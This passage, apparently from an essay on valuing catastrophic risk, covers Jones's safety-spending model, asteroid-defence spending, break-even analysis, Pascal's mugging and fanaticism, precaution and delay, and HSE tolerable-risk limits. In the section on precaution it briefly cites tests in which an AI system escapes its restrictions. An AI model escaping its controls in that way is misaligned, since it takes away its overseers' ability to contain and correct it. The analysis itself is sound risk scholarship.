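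Money spent on safety may not remove the risk, though, so the model also has to include how well it works. A typical person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on safety and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as spending rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a value *V*, discounted by a factor *β* because they come later. The person chooses *x* to maximise

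*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*

In words, the last dollar spent on safety should do as much good as the last dollar of consumption. Jones rearranged this to show the share of income, *s*, that should go to safety:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones thought 0.01 was a cautious guess. At that value, 1% more spending would cut the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The risk is 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of about $56,000 per person, or roughly 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

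The full model replaces the guess about effectiveness with a curve. In Jones's baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The danger comes after ten years. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
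|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |

Because nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen ones, such as a risk from 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend on safety was 8.1% of GDP a year. In 65.1% of the runs it was at least 1%, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year. In 33.1% it was nothing. In most of those runs the risk was low and safety measures hardly worked, so even the first dollar bought less than a dollar's worth of safety. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs with no spending fell to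 12.8%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate them. Someone who gives up 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years pays about $88,000. In return, their chance of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls but compares the benefit with only one year's lost consumption. By Jones's own figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth about 60% of a year's income. Giving up a whole year's income would remove half of that risk, so people would pay 100% of a year's income for something worth 30%. The first dollars reduce risk more than later ones, but even they buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety each. With all ten years counted, the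 best amount to spend in the baseline case is therefore zero. The simple sum needs the same correction, since its 1.8% is a share of one year's income, or about 0.18% a year over a decade.

The simulations use the same method, so their average is too high and their share of runs with no spending is too low. But spending is still worthwhile if the risk is above about 2.4%, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged and all ten years counted. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the optimal spending under the corrected calculation is about 8% of GDP a year. The case for a very large programme therefore depends on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 5%, and expert estimates fall on both sides of the 2.4% threshold.

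It depends just as much on how well safety work reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. A later model measures safety work in computing power instead of money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers an AI company that can take computing power for safety research either from its customers or from research that makes its models more capable. In the baseline, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Taking some from capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. But Gan assumes how quickly safety research lowers the danger, so the results can't show that the research works. They do suggest that a company could do much more of it without delaying new models, though its customers would get worse service.

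### What governments pay to prevent extinction

Asteroids, like AI, could kill everyone, and governments already spend money on defending against them. Chevalier, replying to Jones, used American spending on asteroid defence to work out what price the country puts on a life in practice.

NASA estimates the yearly chance of an asteroid that might end civilisation at about 1 in 700,000, and of one that could cause mass casualties in one area at about 1 in 20,000. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so about 2% of the local collisions would hit it. The yearly chance of a collision that is fatal to the country or a large part of it is therefore about 2.4 in a million. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid, and Chevalier guessed that the whole programme had halved the danger. Over ten years, that would lower the risk to each of 340 million Americans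 by 12 in a million, preventing about 4,000 expected deaths. If the programme cost $3 billion, which is a generous estimate, the country paid about $0.75 million per life saved. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, reduced from $10 million because people will be ten years older when the danger comes.

The calculation is rough, and it makes the American figure too low by assuming that a local impact would kill all 340 million Americans, when an asteroid of that size might destroy a single city. Leaving out local impacts raises the cost to about $1.2 million per life, which is still only a sixth of Jones's figure.

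This low spending might show that Jones's standard is wrong if Americans really cared less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Chevalier mentions that possibility, but also cites a 2023 Pew survey that suggests otherwise. In the survey, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA should not work on it. Chevalier offers other explanations for the low spending. The public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and so put little pressure on politicians. Countries may also hope that somebody else will pay.

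That last problem is called free-riding, and it can stop a worthwhile project even when everyone values lives correctly. Suppose a $100 billion safety programme would prevent 100,000 expected deaths worldwide, worth $1 trillion at $10 million per life. Only about 4% of the people saved would be American, so a US government that counted only its own citizens would see a benefit of about $42 billion and refuse to pay. Every other country could reason the same way. Chevalier thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for asteroids, because AI development is profitable. If one country slows down for safety, others might take more risks to catch up.

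Economists also infer the value of a statistical life from behaviour, such as what people pay for safer cars. A government's spending on asteroid defence is much weaker evidence of what people want, because they can't buy their own share of it as they can with car safety. Chevalier's figures are best read as a description of what governments do. They don't refute Jones's standard, which Chevalier accepts may be right if extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. But they do show that governments are unlikely to spend as much as that standard calls for without some agreement to share the cost.

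### Accidents that eat into the benefits

Most AI accidents will be far less severe than extinction, but there may be many of them. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (July 2026), Brian Jackson of RAND argues that countries and companies should judge AI by its net benefit, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson expects accidents to keep happening because people are adding unpredictable systems to networks that are already complex and tightly connected. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and did about $13 billion of damage, equivalent to about 1,300 deaths at the American value of a statistical life. AI did not cause that failure, but a faulty AI update could spread in the same way.

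Jackson describes four futures, ranging from a large net benefit to a large net cost, and uses the middle two to argue that safety can be a competitive advantage. A country that gets advanced AI second can eventually overtake the leader if its accident costs are 5% lower. As an invented example, suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits, and accidents cost the leader $98 billion a year and the follower 5% less, about $93 billion. The leader gains $2 billion a year and the follower about $7 billion, so a follower that starts five years late catches up in total net benefit about two years after starting.

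But this works only when accidents cost nearly as much as AI is worth. If accidents cost the leader $20 billion a year, the same 5% advantage raises the follower's net benefit from $80 billion to $81 billion, and the follower needs four centuries to catch up. Jackson says that managing risk matters less for competition in the more favourable futures. In this example, it still saves $1 billion a year.

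Analysts can also use break-even analysis to judge whether a particular safety programme is worth its cost. According to RAND, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, which Jackson wrote with David Frelinger in October 2025, examines what would have to be true for prevention and emergency response to justify their costs. Jackson and Frelinger used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as models for AI disasters costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, a RAND study from March 2026, applies break-even analysis to a large national research programme under a range of assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

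Break-even analysis is appealing because it doesn't require knowing the probability of disaster in advance. Suppose a government programme would cost $10 billion a year and prevent one in ten AI disasters of a given size. The programme breaks even when its yearly cost equals the disaster's yearly probability × 0.1 × the harm the disaster would do.

| Disaster | Harm | How often it must happen for the programme to break even |
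|---|---|---|
| Another CrowdStrike | $13 billion | about 8 times a year |
| A severe economic disaster | $1 trillion | once in 10 years |
| One million deaths | $10 trillion | once in 100 years |
| Death of all 340 million Americans | $3,400 trillion | once in 34,000 years |

Analysts could improve their estimates of the harm in the middle rows. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), by Daniel Carpenter, a co-author of *Dark Speculation*, proposes extending the US government's terrorism-insurance exercise to severe AI risks. The fraction of disasters that a programme would prevent is harder to estimate. If this programme prevented one in a hundred disasters instead of one in ten, every disaster in the table would have to be ten times as frequent to justify it.

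If CrowdStrike-sized failures are the worst danger, the programme is a waste of money unless it also prevents many smaller ones. For the failure in the last row, a yearly chance of 1 in 34,000 is enough to justify the whole cost, and no record of use could show that the real chance is lower.

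## How much a very small probability should count

A yearly chance of 1 in 34,000 can justify a large safety programme, but many people feel that some chances are too small to bother with. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Judging hazards by expected harm already implies that the more people a hazard could kill, the smaller its chance must be before we can ignore it. Suppose a safety inspector has time only for hazards that would kill at least 0.01 people a year on average. The inspector can ignore a hazard that would kill one person if its yearly chance is below 1 in 100. For a hazard that would kill 1,000 people, the chance has to be below 1 in 100,000, and for one that would kill all eight billion people alive, below 1 in 800 billion. The philosopher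 Derek Parfit (1981) made the same point. He allowed that people might sensibly disregard a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death, but few of us would want a nuclear engineer to ignore the same chance of killing a million.

Price's example of ignoring the rule is the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 per launch.

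Price concludes that people who want to dismiss a possible catastrophe need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it. Emergency rooms work this way. Because a missed heart attack can be fatal, they examine many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, similarly would require stronger evidence for a safety claim when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse. This is a sound rule for deciding what to investigate, but it does not make the catastrophe more likely, so an assessor should still use the best available estimate of its probability.

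### Counting future lives

A one-in-ten-billion chance of killing eight billion people has an expected harm of 0.8 deaths. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, removing that chance is worth spending up to $8 million. This result is reasonable, since the probability is tiny and $8 million is little compared with what governments spend on safety.

The answer changes if the calculation includes people who would never be born. Suppose that, without the disaster, ten billion people would be born every century for the next 100 million years. That makes 10^16 future lives, so the same one-in-ten-billion chance means an average loss of a million lives.

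| Chance of extinction | Expected loss, people alive now | Expected loss, 10^16 future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10^20 | almost zero | 0.0001 |

The figure of 10^16 is an assumption, because nobody knows how long humanity would otherwise last. People also disagree about whether preventing a birth is as bad as causing a death, or bad at all. This disagreement is about what counts as harm, so it would remain even if the chance of extinction were 50%.

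A result that seems to come from a very small probability can come from the size of the stake instead. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, that rare global catastrophes would "break the formula" for expected value. His example was a disaster affecting everyone in the world, with a probability of 0.000001%, or 1 in 100 million. If it killed everyone alive, its expected harm would be 80 deaths, which is serious but not absurd, so the formula still works in this case.

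### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Even with 10^16 lives at stake, a chance of 1 in 10^20 hardly matters. But someone can always propose a larger stake. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen retells Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises to use magic to give a passer-by a vast number of happy days in exchange for a wallet. Suppose the stranger promises 10^18 happy days, and the passer-by thinks there is a 1 in 10^15 chance that this is true. Handing over the wallet then brings 1,000 happy days on average. If the passer-by still refuses, the stranger can promise 10^21 days, which is a better offer than the first unless it is at least a thousand times less believable.

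Philosophers call the willingness to accept such offers fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines a fanatic as someone who thinks that any guaranteed benefit is worse than a chance of some sufficiently large benefit, however small the chance. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research that has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Multiplying probability by value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

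A fanatic would also let a thousand people die for certain to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough disaster. Critics of AI safety have this reasoning in mind when they complain that talk of extinction could justify anything.

Fanaticism is harder to reject than it looks, because a series of trades that each seem good can leave someone with almost no chance of an enormous payoff. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. The next ticket gives 100 years and works 99.8% of the time. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only a thousandth of its value, so it seems a very good deal. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less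 than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

Anyone who wants to stop trading must accept that, at some point, no gain, however large, is worth a tiny extra risk, while continuing to trade leads to fanaticism. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means rejecting transitivity, a basic principle of comparison.

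### Ignoring chances below a cut-off

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. According to *Summary*, a forum post about Kosonen's paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), the naturalist Buffon set the cut-off at 1 in 10,000 and the mathematician Condorcet set it at 1 in 144,768. Bradley Monton, a present-day defender of the idea, says people can choose their own cut-off within reason.

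A cut-off would let the passer-by keep the wallet, but it gives inconsistent answers about ordinary dangers. The disaster machine's yearly chance of disaster, 1 in 1,000, is above Buffon's cut-off. Its daily chance, about 1 in 365,000, is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's. An inspector who decided once a year whether to let the machine run would therefore count the danger, while one who decided every morning would always ignore it, even though the danger is the same.

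The same thing happens when many people make one decision each. Suppose regulators approve a million different products, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. With either cut-off, every product counts as perfectly safe. But the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

On average there will be one disaster. If each would kill 1,000 people, the regulators have accepted 1,000 expected deaths while counting none.

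In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2023), Gregory Lewis makes the same objection using a more familiar danger. Lewis roughly estimates that someone who crosses a British road without looking has an 8 in a million chance of injury. Under Buffon's cut-off, looking would be pointless, but someone who crossed this way once a day for fifty years would have about a 14% chance of injury.

A defender of the cut-off can reply that it should apply to the combined risk of all the decisions, not to each one. This works for the regulators, but it requires a rule about which decisions belong together. According to the forum summary, Kosonen thinks spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. A reduction of 1 in 100,000 is below Buffon's cut-off, so one such programme would be ignored, while ten together would reach the cut-off and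 count in full. If the group includes everyone's decisions, hardly any real danger falls below the cut-off.

The effect of a cut-off also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. A 1% chance that a robot breaks someone's arm is made up of many smaller chances, such as the chance that it happens in the kitchen at 10:04. If each of these falls below the cut-off, the whole 1% is ignored. Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix called tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores, except to break ties, only the extremes at each end whose combined probability is below the cut-off. The broken arm then counts, however finely anyone describes it. But the million products still look safe if the regulators judge them one at a time.

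### Limiting how much a disaster can count

The economist Kenneth Arrow and others preferred to limit the value at stake. If each extra happy day adds less to the value of a life, and that value has a ceiling, the mugger cannot keep improving the offer. Jones's utility function 7 − 1/*c* has such a ceiling.

A limit on harm is much less plausible than a limit on benefits. Suppose an assessor treats every disaster that kills at least ten billion people as equally bad. A 1.01% chance of killing ten billion would then be worse than a 1% chance of killing ten trillion. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that harm has a limit, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad. They add that a limit would make present choices depend on remote events. If terrible things in a distant galaxy had already brought the universe close to the limit, a new catastrophe on Earth would hardly matter.

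If harm has no limit, though, the expected loss can be infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind, which he called the dismal theorem, in 2009 while studying climate change. Because scientists have limited data, they are uncertain about both the most likely damage and how widely the possibilities spread around it. The second uncertainty creates a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse.

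Jones's function shows how this can go wrong, because well-being has an upper bound but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. At today's consumption of 1, well-being is 6. The probabilities in the table are invented. Each further tenfold fall in consumption is 10 times less likely than the last with the fat tail, and 100 times less likely with the thin tail.

| Consumption falls to | Loss of well-being | Expected loss, fat tail | Expected loss, thin tail |
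|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 0.001 × 9 = 0.009 | 0.001 × 9 = 0.009 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0.0001 × 99 ≈ 0.01 | 0.00001 × 99 ≈ 0.001 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 0.00001 × 999 ≈ 0.01 | 0.0000001 × 999 ≈ 0.0001 |

With the thin tail, the total levels off at about 0.01 however many rows follow, but with the fat tail every new row adds another 0.01, so the total has no limit. Weitzman's theorem is about how much people would give up today to have slightly more in the worst futures, but it works the same way. If the theorem held without qualification, society should give up almost everything to make those futures a little less bad.

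William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probabilities have to fall slowly enough as outcomes get worse, and the loss of well-being has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. People accept small risks of death to drive to work, so they do not behave as if the second condition were true. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all eight billion people alive would cost $80,000 trillion, which is enormous but finite.

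Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity, but as Weitzman emphasised, the answer is still sensitive to how bad the worst case can be. In the fat-tailed example, the expected loss is about 0.03 if consumption cannot fall below a thousandth of today's level, and about 0.06 if it can fall to a millionth. Anyone assessing a fat-tailed risk should therefore report results for several worst cases.

Even a finitely bad disaster can dominate a decision. Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, points out that the option most likely to turn out best may still be the wrong one if it carries a small chance of a great disaster. For example, the disaster machine does better than the steady one in most years, but it may still be the wrong choice.

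### Accepting the result

A few philosophers accept fanaticism. Wilkinson names Blaise Pascal, Parfit and Alan Hájek, and argues that people's dislike of fanaticism is weak evidence against it because they judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, mock jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million.

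Parfit (1984) used voting to show that a tiny chance can matter. A vote in a close American state had about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and the country had 200 million people. If the better candidate would benefit each of them by $100 on average, the expected benefit of the vote is 200 million × $100 ÷ 100 million = $200, which is a good reason to spend an hour voting.

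This is a strong argument against cut-offs, but it doesn't establish fanaticism. Close elections happen often enough for such votes to matter sometimes. By contrast, if eight billion people each took a gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance 1,000 times a day for a million years, they would make about 3 × 10^21 attempts and would almost certainly never win. Wilkinson replies that the universe may contain infinitely many people making such choices, but that is a large assumption to use to justify letting someone die of malaria.

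Fanaticism also runs into problems with infinite values. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic has to prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any finite benefit. Ordinary reasons for acting, such as preventing a robot from injuring someone, could then at most break ties. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people can set decision theory aside without being irrational when it gives terrible answers about huge values.

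Schwitzgebel's advice is reasonable for the mugger and the devil, but people could use it as an excuse to abandon the tool whenever its answer is inconvenient. Lewis offers a useful safeguard by pointing out that airlines, engineers and insurers routinely act on risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, which most people regard as ordinary prudence. An assessor who wants to dismiss a risk in that range needs a better reason than its small probability.

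### Precaution and the risks of refusing

When nobody can estimate a probability, some people turn to the precautionary principle. Its strongest form forbids a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. Sunstein rejects this version because it would forbid every option, which is much the same reason Kaplan and Garrick gave against demanding zero risk.

Sunstein defends a narrower version of the precautionary principle for catastrophic risks. If the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can say how likely it is, a society can reasonably pay to guard against it, much as a family insures its house. The precautions must not cost too much or create equally serious dangers. Sunstein thinks governments need such a principle partly because politicians postpone measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later.

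Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, applies precaution to AI systems more intelligent than people. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system would behave as its developers intend, so Bengio would accept slower progress, including a slightly later cure for cancer, while researchers look for ways to control the danger.

The main objection to judging a technology by its worst case is that refusing it can also lead to an unlikely disaster. Suppose an AI system would have a 1 in a million chance each year of causing human extinction, but would also help doctors stop new diseases, cutting the yearly chance of extinction from a pandemic from 5 in a million to 2 in a million. The total yearly risk would be 3 in a million with the system and 5 in a million without it, so refusing the system would be more dangerous. If the system's own risk were 1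 in 1,000, refusing it would be far safer. The worst case is extinction in all of these scenarios, so even a very rough estimate of the probabilities is more useful than a rule about worst cases.

This objection also weakens the case for accepting the mugger's offer. The passer-by has no more reason to expect a magical reward for paying than for refusing, so the two chances may cancel out. Such chances don't cancel out when there is evidence on one side, such as tests in which an AI system escapes its restrictions.

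The case for a precaution is strongest when it requires little sacrifice and creates no comparable danger, as with a remote stop that works when the main network fails. A permanent ban on a technology that could save many lives needs a much fuller comparison of benefits and harms.

### When it pays to wait

Delaying a technology is less drastic than refusing it, and can be worthwhile even when adopting it now has a positive expected value. Suppose a country can adopt a technology now or in a year, and will have a use for it until twenty years from now. The technology brings $10 billion a year in net benefits if it is sound, but there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw and does $30 billion a year of net harm instead. If the country can never give the technology up, adopting it now has an expected value of 0.8 × $200 billion − 0.2 × $600 billion = $40 billion.

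If a year of research would reveal any flaw, waiting is worth much more. The country would lose a year of benefits but would never adopt a flawed technology, so the expected value is 0.8 × $190 billion = $152 billion. The advantage disappears if the research would reveal nothing about flaws, or if the country can abandon the technology when a flaw appears.

| Situation | Adopt now | Wait a year |
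|---|---|---|
| Permanent, and a year of research reveals any flaw | $40 billion | $152 billion |
| Permanent, and a year of waiting reveals nothing | $40 billion | $38 billion |
| Reversible, and only a year of use reveals a flaw | $154 billion | $146 billion |

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build this idea into a model of a whole economy. Their planner cares only about expected value and has no special dislike of risk. Each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have switched will be unable to go back. An industry should switch when

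this year's gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × the lasting loss from being stuck

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and *η* is the chance that the industry then cannot go back. Acemoglu and Lensman's example uses 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5%. With these numbers, an industry should wait to adopt the technology until a year's gain is more than 0.5% of the lasting loss.

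Every year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. After twenty such years, the 20% falls to about 8%, and after forty to about 3%. The industries where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first. In the example, every industry has switched after about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. The switch should be slower when growth is faster because the damage a disaster would do grows with the technology's abilities. Companies left to themselves would switch too early, since they bear only part of the damage.

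These long delays depend on the model's assumption that society discovers the danger at the same rate whether every industry uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use. If people can also reverse course, learning is then a reason to adopt sooner, and it can even justify adopting a technology that would otherwise not be worth the risk. Suppose a technology brings $1 billion of benefits in each of two periods and, if harmful, does $4 billion of damage in each. Without learning, it is worth using only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If the first period reveals the harm and people can then stop, the limit rises to 40%.

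Gans also finds reasons for caution when adoption is permanent, but a limited trial can be better than full use or none. Suppose that in the country above, a trial at 1% of full scale would reveal any flaw within a year, and only the trial itself would be permanent. The trial would then be worth about $151 billion, nearly as much as waiting for perfect research. But in Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of full adoption, so a 1% trial would miss the flaw 99 times in 100.

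A pause in AI development is useful only if researchers learn something that lowers the risk, for example by testing safeguards or studying existing failures. Otherwise, it just postpones the benefits. Some dangers may also depend on abilities that no current system has, in which case years without a disaster are weak evidence about how safe later systems will be.

### Ordinary robot accidents and extinction

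Almost none of these disputes affects a judgement about ordinary robot accidents. A robot that crushes a worker or falls on a child does limited harm, however many future generations there are. Even the household fleet's worst accident would kill about 300 people, and its maker can estimate the chance of that in tenths of a percent. Expected harm is enough to judge such cases, and ignoring probabilities below some cut-off would only cause mistakes. For example, if each of the 10,000 robots has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous fault every day, a company that ignored that chance would overlook three or four expected faults a year.

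Irreversibility matters a little for robots, mainly as a reason to keep decisions reversible. A company that can recall a machine or undo an update can learn from careful use, but a company whose robots have replaced the only people who knew how to do a job may be unable to go back.

The disputes could matter a great deal for extinction risk, but less than people often suppose. Bengio rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager because the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm from AI. Even the 0.12% estimate from the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project is twelve times Buffon's cut-off. With eight billion people alive, that estimate implies nearly ten million expected deaths. Someone who rejects fanaticism and gives no weight to future generations still has strong reasons to reduce a risk of that size.

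Some fairly small reductions in extinction risk are worth funding even if only living people count. If $1 billion of safety work lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, it would save 80,000 living people on average, at $12,500 each, far below the usual value of $10 million per life. Counting 10^16 future lives would make the work over a million times more valuable but wouldn't change the decision to fund it.

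The disputes are decisive when the reduction in risk is so small that the benefit to living people alone cannot justify its cost. Suppose a $1 billion project would lower the chance of extinction by one in ten billion. It would save 0.8 living people on average, which makes it a bad investment unless future lives count too. If 10^16 of them do, it is an excellent one. But nobody can measure a change of one in ten billion, and a small chance of error in the analysis could easily outweigh it. Nate Soares, who then directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Conn that attention should go where it would do the most good, which may not be where the expected harm is largest. For such a project, the evidence that it would lower the risk at all deserves more scrutiny than the number of future lives.

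## Setting a limit: what nuclear power, aviation, robotics and AI companies use

If regulators only weigh expected harm against benefits, large enough benefits can justify almost any danger. Some regulators therefore add a tolerable-risk limit, a stated probability above which they refuse an activity whatever its benefits.

Britain first developed its risk limits for nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE recalled that many experts had thought the subject too difficult for the public. It published its nuclear guide in 1988 and then extended the scheme to other industries.

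### Three bands

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three bands.

| Band | One person's yearly chance of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
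| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more |

A tolerable risk is one that people live with for some benefit, provided someone keeps it under review. HSE puts the background risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, at about 1 in 100 a year, so an added risk of one in a million a year raises it by only about 0.01%.

The upper limits rarely rule out an activity. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 British workers in farming and forestry died at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. Both rates are far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

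A limit on individual risk does not account for how many people might die together, so HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents at industrial sites. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where, after improvements, ministers judged the risk to people living nearby just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so applying it to robots or AI is questionable.

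Safety engineers often confuse the two kinds of limit, according to Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Some wrongly assume, for instance, that the individual limit becomes ten times stricter when ten people share a danger. Stanley and colleagues also describe an accident that would kill six operators from a pool of 30 and four maintenance technicians from a pool of eight. Although more operators would die, each technician is in more danger, with a 1 in 2 chance of being among the dead compared with 1 in 5 for each operator.

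HSE is stricter about new homes than existing ones. It advises planners to refuse most new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face a yearly risk above 10 in a million, a tenth of the general limit for the public. It reasons that refusing permission costs little compared with making an existing site safer. The same reasoning would justify a stricter limit for a robot still being designed than for one already in thousands of homes.

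### As low as reasonably practicable

An operator that meets the limit but is still in the tolerable band must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly out of proportion to the gain. This is the ALARP test, and its legal meaning goes back to the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

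ALARP can require a company to install a safety measure that costs more than it is worth, which an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject. The invented fleet of 10,000 household robots has a 0.0022 chance each year of all thrashing at once. A better remote stop that failed once in 100 times instead of once in ten would prevent about 0.015 expected deaths a year, worth about $150,000. If it cost $300,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary test, but the company might well have to install it under ALARP. If it cost $15 million a year, the company could refuse. HSE has no formula for costs between those two figures, though it allows costs to exceed benefits by more when the risk is larger to begin with.

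Inspectors seldom need this calculation, because they first check whether an employer follows recognised good practice, such as fitting a guard over moving parts. If a technology is too new to have recognised good practice, the employer has to compare the risk with the cost of reducing it. This probably applies now to makers of robots with learned controllers.

### Frequency-fatality curves

A frequency-fatality curve, or F-N curve, shows the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people. Engineers plot it on axes where each step is a tenfold change, and compare it with a limit line.

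Stanley and colleagues explain how HSE's guidance of 2012 turned the single point for 50 deaths into a line. The line has a slope of −1, which means that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Since 50 deaths may happen once in 5,000 years, the limit for any N is 0.01/N a year. The household fleet compares with it as follows:

| Deaths, at least | Fleet's chance per year | Limit per year |
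|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 200 |
| 20 | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 30,000 |

The fleet is within the limit for small accidents and slightly over it for the largest one. The company could bring the fleet within the limit by using the better remote stop, which would make the largest accident a tenth as likely.

A limit line with a slope of −1 gives no extra weight to large accidents. The steady machine kills one person every year, which is 100 times its limit of 1 in 100. The disaster machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people, which is also 100 times its limit of 1 in 100,000.

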